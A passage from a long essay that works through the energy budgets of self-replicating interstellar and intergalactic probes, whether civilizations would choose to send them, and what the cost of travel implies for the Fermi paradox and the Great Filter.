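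Finally, the probes go straight to their targets. Earlier models had colonists hop from star to star, but coasting takes no energy, so stopovers save none. At 0.8c there are 762 million galaxies within reach, and sending two probes to each, in case one hits something, requires 1.52 billion probes. Each carries 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, for a total of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. If the swarm converts a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of that, they deliver 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts, enough to supply the whole fleet's energy in six hours. The launches themselves could take longer.

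| Method of stopping | Launch mass | Speed | Probes | Total energy (joules) | Swarm time, 30-gram replicator | Swarm time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tons | 0.5c | 231 million | 1.13 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tons | 0.8c | 1.52 billion | 1.37 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 0.99c | 165 billion | 5.27 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
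| No rocket, slowed by cosmic expansion | 1 kg | 0.99c | 165 billion | 9.05 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last column shows how much depends on the replicator's weight. With Freitas's 500-ton replicator, a civilization would have to give up its star's entire output for 750 to 11,400 years. That is brief by cosmic standards, but few societies would consider it a small commitment. Settling one galaxy is a far smaller project. The replicators that arrived in each galaxy would build swarms of their own and launch probes at its stars, reaching nearly all of them in two or three generations.

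### Thirty grams against a thousand tons

The 20-kilogram fusion probe allows a direct comparison with Drake. At half the speed of light its kinetic energy is 2.8 × 10¹⁷ joules. Drake's braking colony ship needed 8 × 10²² at a fifth of that speed, nearly 300,000 times as much. (Drake's figure includes losses. Counting the launcher's waste as well brings the ratio down to about 140,000.)

Each kilogram of replicator, though, takes over 9 × 10¹⁸ joules to deliver, more than 100 times Drake's figure for each kilogram of ship, because the probe travels five times as fast. The probe needs less energy overall only because its payload is 33 million times lighter. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what has to arrive, not about physics.

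At 0.1c, the speed of Drake's ship, the same replicator would need only about 70 grams of rocket and fuel. The launch would take about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 12 million kilowatt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, and with half the electricity wasted, that would cost about $2.5 million. A 500-ton replicator at this speed would need about 7.5 × 10²⁰ joules before losses, more than the kinetic energy of Drake's ship. Self-replication means the sender pays only for the first voyage, but that voyage is cheap only if the replicator is very small.

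### Weak points in the budget

Armstrong and Sandberg thought their most vulnerable assumptions were the efficiency of the rockets and the density of intergalactic dust. Both numbers appear in exponents. If half as much of the fuel's energy reached the exhaust, the 0.8c fusion probe would weigh 3,000 tons instead of 14 tons, and the 0.5c probe would weigh 300 kilograms instead of 20.

They also assumed that engines and tanks make up 5 per cent of the rocket's mass and that the probe feeds them into the exhaust as it slows, until only the 30-gram replicator remains. It is hard to see how a fusion engine could keep working while it shrinks to nothing. If one kilogram of engine had to survive to the end, the probe for 0.5c would weigh about 700 kilograms at launch. It would still need about 8,000 times less energy than Drake's ship, so a mistake of this size would not defeat the slower version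 of the argument.

Dust is a more serious problem for the fast probes. The number that must set out for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of particles big enough to destroy it. For the longest trips at 0.99c this comes to about 31, and Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 40. If dangerous dust were ten times as dense, it would be about 7 × 10¹⁴. They also assumed a cross-section of one square centimetre while coasting. A 15-ton probe as dense as water would have to fold itself into a needle 150 kilometres long. A stubbier craft one square metre across would multiply the exponent by 10,000, and without shielding, which they left out of the calculation, practically none would arrive. The 20-kilogram probe needs a needle of only 200 metres. Since dust is much thicker inside galaxies, they conceded that it may not be feasible to launch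 directly from the Sun, and suggested staging points outside the Milky Way.

A coilgun that accelerated probes at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, roughly what an artillery shell withstands, would need a barrel four times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to reach 0.8c. To reach 0.1c, it would need a barrel about 4.6 million kilometres long. Lasers would not need a barrel, and probes might also gain speed from gravitational slingshots. Gould (2022), in *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"*, calculated that a spacecraft swinging past a small black hole near the galaxy's centre could leave at 0.1c, with the strength of steel as the main limit. The spacecraft would first have to reach the black hole, then pass it with an accuracy of about one kilometre. Gould also proposed a slower network, with pairs of white dwarfs as hubs, in which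 spacecraft would travel at 0.002c and could explore the whole Milky Way in about ten million years.

Breakthrough Starshot gives some idea of what a real launcher might cost. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 as a $100 million research programme for sending gram-scale sails past Alpha Centauri at 0.2c, pushed by a laser on the ground. Kevin Parkin's 2018 paper, *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, put the laser installation at about $8 billion and the energy for each sail at about $6 million, assuming that lasers and optics become far cheaper than they are now. At those prices, the installation would cost as much as the energy for more than 1,300 launches, so the average cost per launch would fall sharply as more sails were sent. But Starshot's sails couldn't stop at their destination, so they couldn't replicate there. *Scientific American* reported in 2025 that the project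 was on hold.

Building the swarm takes more energy than the launches it powers. Taking Mercury apart requires at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules to overcome the planet's gravity, compared with 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules to launch the fusion fleet. The collectors supply this energy themselves, so the sender has to provide only the first square kilometre of them and the machines that come with it. The 31-year construction time is less certain. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how fast the energy supply could grow, but the miners and factories would have to multiply just as fast. Freitas's seed grew at 1.3 per cent a year, and at that rate the swarm would take about 2,900 years to build.

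### No machine has done it yet

The argument so far assumes a machine that can turn raw rock into a working copy of itself, and nobody has built one. Such a machine must make every part it contains, including the parts of the tools that make the parts, a requirement engineers call closure. Computer chips are the hardest parts to make. Freitas found that the equipment for making them fast enough would outweigh the rest of the seed, so in his design the seed spends its first 267 years building machines to build that equipment. Early versions could approach closure gradually by making their own heavy parts and importing the electronics.

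In a 2025 paper, Ellery calls full replication a "near-term capability for humanity" that may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which he expects to become practical within half a century. He describes a 20-ton factory module on the Moon that would extract metals, glass, ceramics and silicone plastics from lunar rock, recycle nearly all its chemicals and bring in asteroid material for whatever the Moon lacks. A simple nuclear reactor made of local materials would supply its two megawatts of power. An earlier abstract, *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, describes work towards 3D printing entire robotic machines from extraterrestrial resources.

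These are plausible chemical routes and component projects, but they don't show that one machine can run all the reactions unattended, assemble the result and repair itself. Ellery has also spent years developing the technology he is forecasting. Biology offers stronger evidence that replication is possible, since bacteria and acorns already do it. But they do it in water and air, with food or soil at hand, while Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator would have to start on a bare asteroid. A 20-ton module is nearly 700,000 times heavier than that replicator. Even if Ellery is right about when replicators will arrive, the first ones will be far too heavy for the cheap launches.

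### Replicators that nobody dares release

In *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), Sagan and Newman replied to Tipler that a sensible civilization would never release such machines. By Ellery's account of their argument, probes that copied themselves without limit would consume the galaxy within about 150 generations, leaving some 10⁴⁷ of them to cannibalize each other. On this view, no saving in launch energy makes up for the risk a replicator poses to its maker.

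Ellery replies that copying can be stopped, since living things also replicate and still go extinct. Designers could limit the number of generations, as cells in the body can divide only so many times, and use error-correcting codes to keep the instructions from mutating. Freitas had already included a similar check for errors. His seed carries six copies of its instructions, reads two of them whenever it needs a large block of data, and consults a third if they disagree.

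Direct launches make a generation limit more practical. A probe that hops between neighbouring stars may need hundreds of generations to cross the galaxy, and a limit low enough to be safe would end the expansion early. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations of voyages. The replicators would still have to multiply many times within each system to build a swarm, so the limit would have to count those copies separately. It would also have to work at every destination, thousands or millions of years from anyone who could correct a mistake. Error correction also wouldn't stop a builder from leaving the limit out on purpose.

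## Whether every civilization would decline, and what follows for the Great Filter

### Whether a probe would repay its senders

Even a cheap probe would be a waste if its senders got nothing back. In 2018, the researcher Carl Shulman concluded on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium that a self-replicating probe could be an excellent investment even at the interest rates of the time. The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface in a year is about a million times the energy he allowed for a mission. A Dyson swarm would collect about two billion times that amount each year, and a star like the Sun shines for billions of years. A probe that built a swarm at its destination could therefore eventually harvest at least 10²⁵ times the energy used for its voyage.

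Shipping that energy home would be slow or wasteful, but the colony could send back information. Its computers could do scientific research, design machines or search for new kinds of entertainment, which Shulman called "Extrasolar Hollywood". The home system would gain if it would otherwise have spent even a trivial share of its own resources on such work.

The senders would have to wait, though. A probe travelling at 0.1c reaches a star ten light years away after 100 years, and its first transmission takes another ten years to get back. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the payoff after 110 years must be about 30 times the cost. At 0.01c, the wait is 1,010 years and the payoff must be about 2 × 10¹³ times the cost. Other discount rates give very different answers:

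| Discount rate per year | Payoff needed at 0.1c, as a multiple of cost | Payoff needed at 0.01c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 3% | about 30 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 7% | about 2,900 | 7 × 10³¹ |
| 10% | about 110,000 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |

These multiples apply to a probe that has something valuable to send as soon as it arrives. If it first had to spend 500 years growing a factory, as Freitas's seed would, the multiple at 0.1c and 3 per cent would rise from 30 to more than 100 million.

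Even 100 million looks small next to 10²⁵, but energy at another star is worth only what the senders would pay for the information it produces, and a society with more research and entertainment than it can use might not pay much for more. It is easy to believe in a thirtyfold return, but not in one of 2 × 10¹³. Shulman accepted that probes at 0.01c or slower would need low discount rates or fast construction.

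Interest rates may also be very different by the time anyone can build such a probe. If robots could double the home economy every few months, nobody would tie up capital for a century. Shulman expected such growth to reach the limits of the solar system fairly soon, after which rates would depend on how patient investors were. Very long lives would make them more patient, but a 2 per cent annual wealth tax would still force them to discount by at least 2 per cent, and wars and revolutions would have a similar effect. He cited the climate economist Martin Weitzman to argue that this effect is limited. If there is one chance in ten that a stable regime will soon protect investments indefinitely, a very patient investor can still value a distant payoff at about a tenth of its full amount, however insecure investments are otherwise.

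The calculation also assumes that the people who pay for the probe will still own what it produces light years away and centuries later. Shulman thought extraordinarily stable artificial intelligence might enforce their claim. If the colony became another trading partner, everyone at home would benefit whether or not they had helped to pay, so each possible backer would have a reason to let others fund it. A large government could still fund the mission, and rich people might pay for a place on it. These problems could easily discourage most investors, but Shulman doubted that poor returns explain the silence, because so many different civilizations would all have to be discouraged.

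### Probes as insurance

In May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov offered a reason why every civilization might decline to settle the galaxy. According to Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Popov expects civilizations to grow so complex that they hand strategic decisions to AI. If the main motives for settling the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would have little reason to do it.

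Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, agrees that an AI might reject an empire but thinks it would still want backups. A single planetary system can fall to war, an engineered disease or a failure of the AI itself, and small probes could carry archives, genomes and machine designs beyond its reach. In Ivliev's analysis, they are worth sending if

p × V > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization without backups, V is the value it puts on its survival and heritage, and c is the cost as a share of its energy budget. Ivliev imagines launching one ten-kilogram probe a year at 0.01c, until each of roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light years has received one. Each launch takes 4.5 × 10¹³ joules before losses, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of collector in nine hours. For a civilization that uses 10¹⁶ watts,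 c is about one part in seven billion.

The formula treats the backup as certain to work and leaves out what people want to save. An archive orbiting another star does nothing for someone who mainly wants to stay alive. But the programme would use so little of the energy budget that these omissions hardly matter. If survival is worth the whole energy budget, so that V is 1, a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe would justify the programme even if the backup had only one chance in a million of being useful.

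The need for patience is a bigger difficulty, as it was for Shulman's investors. A civilization that discounts the future at 3 per cent gives almost no weight to disasters a thousand years away, let alone a billion. It might also find better insurance nearby, since Shulman noted that isolated bases in Antarctica or under the sea would protect people more cheaply than space colonies for some time to come. Interstellar backups make sense for a civilization that has already dealt with its nearer risks and cares about the very distant future. Popov's argument could explain why most civilizations stay home, but to explain the Fermi paradox it would have to apply to those patient ones too.

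### One exception is enough

Suppose 1,000 civilizations have arisen in the galaxy, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of starting an expansion that continues without it. The chance that none does so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. With only ten civilizations it would be about 90 per cent, so the argument from a single exception works only if a fairly large number of civilizations have arisen. The exception must also be an expansion that keeps going, since Drake's explanation allows for a few missions that lead to no further expansion.

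A long lifetime has the same effect as a large number of civilizations. If a civilization lasts a billion years and has an independent 1 per cent chance of launching in each million years, it has 1,000 chances and is almost certain to launch eventually. Hart makes this point about the contemplative planet of Vega.

A civilization could also expand without all its members agreeing to it. Armstrong and Sandberg listed five possible motives for expansion, two of which require only a subgroup. Space enthusiasts, certain religious groups, or utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy lives might want to colonize for its own sake. Criminals or victims of oppression might want to escape. The other three motives apply to whoever is in charge, who might expand to stop such groups from leaving, to survive a catastrophe, or to keep other civilizations from taking the territory first.

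In a rich enough system, a subgroup could supply the energy for a starship. If one in a million of the 10²² inhabitants of Drake's home colonies wanted to send one, the group would number 10¹⁶ people. A ship that can brake at its destination would require about 8 million joules from each of them, or a little over two kilowatt-hours. At 40 kilowatts per person, each would use that much in 200 seconds.

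A government could forbid interstellar launches. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson accepted that his evolutionary argument for expansion fails in a society that does not let its members act on different views. He thought that permanently stopping variation and selection would take a strong world government that controlled childbearing, local economic growth and the spread of ideas. Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, but European states kept exploring. A ban would also have to hold in each civilization separately. Armstrong and Sandberg noted that a government determined to prevent escapes might send out "police probes", which would itself be an expansion.

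A single decision could keep every other civilization at home if the first to expand filled the galaxy with quiet probes that stopped later civilizations from building their own. Armstrong and Sandberg thought their calculations left this possibility largely intact, because it does not require many civilizations to reach the same conclusion. But it does require travel to be cheap for the first civilization, so it cannot rescue the cost explanation.

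### A barrier that binds everyone

The cost explanation has a better answer to the argument from a single exception. Multiplying 0.99 by itself a thousand times is correct only if the civilizations choose independently, but they all live under the same physics. A true barrier to interstellar travel would stop enthusiasts, refugees and governments alike, so every civilization could stay home without the remarkable coincidence of all of them preferring to.

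Silence can even count as evidence for such a barrier. Suppose we know that 1,000 civilizations exist and initially think a barrier is as likely as not. Silence is certain if there is a barrier and has a probability of 0.00004 if there isn't, so observing it would make a barrier more than 20,000 times as likely as no barrier. This result depends on assuming that the civilizations exist. If we don't know whether they do, their absence explains the silence just as well.

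A high price alone would not make every civilization decline interstellar travel, because civilizations with different budgets can respond to the same price differently. Armstrong and Sandberg suggested several limits that might apply to all of them. Some tasks may be impossible to automate, or it may be impossible to accelerate large objects to high speed, send them reliably over long distances or keep them working for very long periods. Corbet's ceiling on technology, shared by every species, is a version of this idea.

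Only a limit on speed combined with a limit on how long machines can last would prevent interstellar travel altogether. Dust might make 0.1c impossible, but a probe at 0.01c would hit each grain with a hundredth of the energy and could still reach Proxima Centauri in 422 years. If no machine could last more than 200 years, even in hibernation, that probe would fail after two light years. Nobody has shown that either limit exists near these values, and Armstrong and Sandberg knew of no theoretical reason why the technologies their plan needs should be impossible.

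### Expansion that leaves gaps

An expansion might also run out of colonists before it fills the galaxy. In *The Fermi Paradox*, Geoffrey Landis (1998) modeled this possibility with percolation theory, the mathematics of how a fluid spreads through a porous material. In Landis's model, ships have a limited range, so each colony can settle only the nearest stars. Some colonies establish new ones, and the rest never do.

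How far settlement spreads depends on how many colonies found others. Suppose each colony has five unsettled stars within range, and each new colony has probability p of settling the stars within its range. A colony that does so will produce, on average, 5p colonies that do the same. If p is below 20 per cent, that average is less than one and the expansion dies out. The threshold is higher in real space because neighbouring colonies compete for the same stars. On a cubic grid, where every site has six neighbours, it is about 31 per cent. Just above the threshold, settlement spreads without limit but leaves large empty regions surrounded by colonies that have stopped expanding, and Earth could be in one of these regions.

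This model is attractive because it does not require every colony to stop expanding. Cost limits the range and preference limits p, but nearly a third of colonies could keep expanding on that grid without filling it. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XV* presents the limit on expansion as a consequence of relativity, which would make it a physical limit that applies to every civilization. Relativity does not, however, determine how many colonies lose interest in expanding.

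However, a colony's refusal to expand has to be permanent. One that stays home for 10,000 years and then starts colonizing counts as one that carries on, so p can only rise with time. Another objection comes from a later expansion model, described in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), which gives no support to Landis's explanation. In that model, the Earth is very unlikely to lie in a void large enough for us to have remained undiscovered after more than a century of radio broadcasts. This objection assumes that the colonists are listening and would respond.

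Self-replicating probes create a further problem. Keith Wiley (2011) thought the Fermi paradox much harder to solve if galactic expansion is purposeful. A purposeful programme could avoid both of Landis's restrictions. Its designers could instruct every probe to keep copying itself, which would bring p close to 1, apart from breakdowns. They could also launch probes directly at distant stars. Percolation is a more convincing account of independent colonies than of machines carrying out a plan, unless the machines wear out after a short distance.

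### How the price of travel changes the Great Filter

The last step of Hanson's filter leads from our present stage to travel between the stars. If cost blocks that step, part of the filter lies ahead of us but doesn't threaten our survival. Hanson allowed for this in *The Great Filter*, writing that if fast travel is "much harder than it looks", we have good chances of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system at any substantial speed, and a smaller filter remains to be explained.

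The appendix to Hanson's essay shows why speed matters. Let F(t) be the probability that a given unit of space has produced an expanding civilization by time t. Adding up spherical shells of space at every distance r gives the expected number of expansions that have reached us by the present time T:

N = ∫ 4πr² F(T − r/v) dr

Hanson set the speed of expansion, v, equal to the speed of light. Since no expanding civilization seems to have reached us, N cannot be much more than one, so F must be extremely small. If v is lower, N falls with the cube of v, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At 0.1c, civilizations could have reached us from only a thousandth as much space, so F could be a thousand times larger without making the silence surprising.

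This reduction arises because slow ships from distant galaxies could not have reached us yet. Ships from elsewhere in the Milky Way would have had ample time to arrive, even at 0.01c. Slow travel therefore does little to explain our own galaxy's silence, and only a barrier to travel between neighbouring stars would fully explain why nobody has come.

Evidence that travel is cheap has the opposite effect, but it doesn't tell us where the filter lies. Suppose there are three possible explanations for the silence: life is rare, civilizations die before they expand, or they stay home because travel costs too much. Someone starts with probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 per cent. Engineers then build a small working replicator, an achievement that is ten times less likely if travel really is too costly than under either of the other explanations. The probabilities change as follows:

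| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Life is rare | 40% | 63% |
| Civilizations die | 20% | 31% |
| Travel costs too much | 40% | 6% |

Rare life was twice as likely as early death before the discovery, and it still is. Evidence about biology could distinguish between them. Hanson argued that finding independently evolved life on Mars would be bad news, because it would show that one of the early steps was easy and leave more of the filter ahead of us. A radio signal from another civilization would be worse news. But if interstellar travel is impossible for everyone, neither finding would be as alarming, since the cost of travel could explain why surviving civilizations never reach us.

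The Great Filter must be larger if civilizations can travel between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that, at half the speed of light, civilizations setting out two billion years ago could have reached us from 2.57 million galaxies. At 99% of the speed of light the number is 16.7 million, and with a start five billion years ago it is 388 million. Something must have prevented expansion from every one of those galaxies, or at least expansion that we would have noticed.

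Including other galaxies weakens some explanations much more than others. Suppose that by two billion years ago one star in a million had produced a civilization at our stage, or about 250,000 civilizations in the Milky Way. If extinction alone explains their absence, the chance of surviving to expand must be below roughly one in 250,000. Extending the same assumption to 2.57 million similar galaxies lowers that limit to one in 640 billion. Hanson already thought it unlikely that only one world in a million at our stage escapes destruction. The probability of life arising is so uncertain that it could be low enough to explain the absence of civilizations in either case, though Armstrong and Sandberg noted that it would have to be many orders of magnitude lower than if only the Milky Way were considered.

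They counted this as good news for humanity, because extinction is a less plausible explanation if it has to happen so reliably. In the three-way example, learning that travel between stars is cheap raised the probability that civilizations die from 20 to 31 per cent. Learning that travel between galaxies is also cheap could lower it again.
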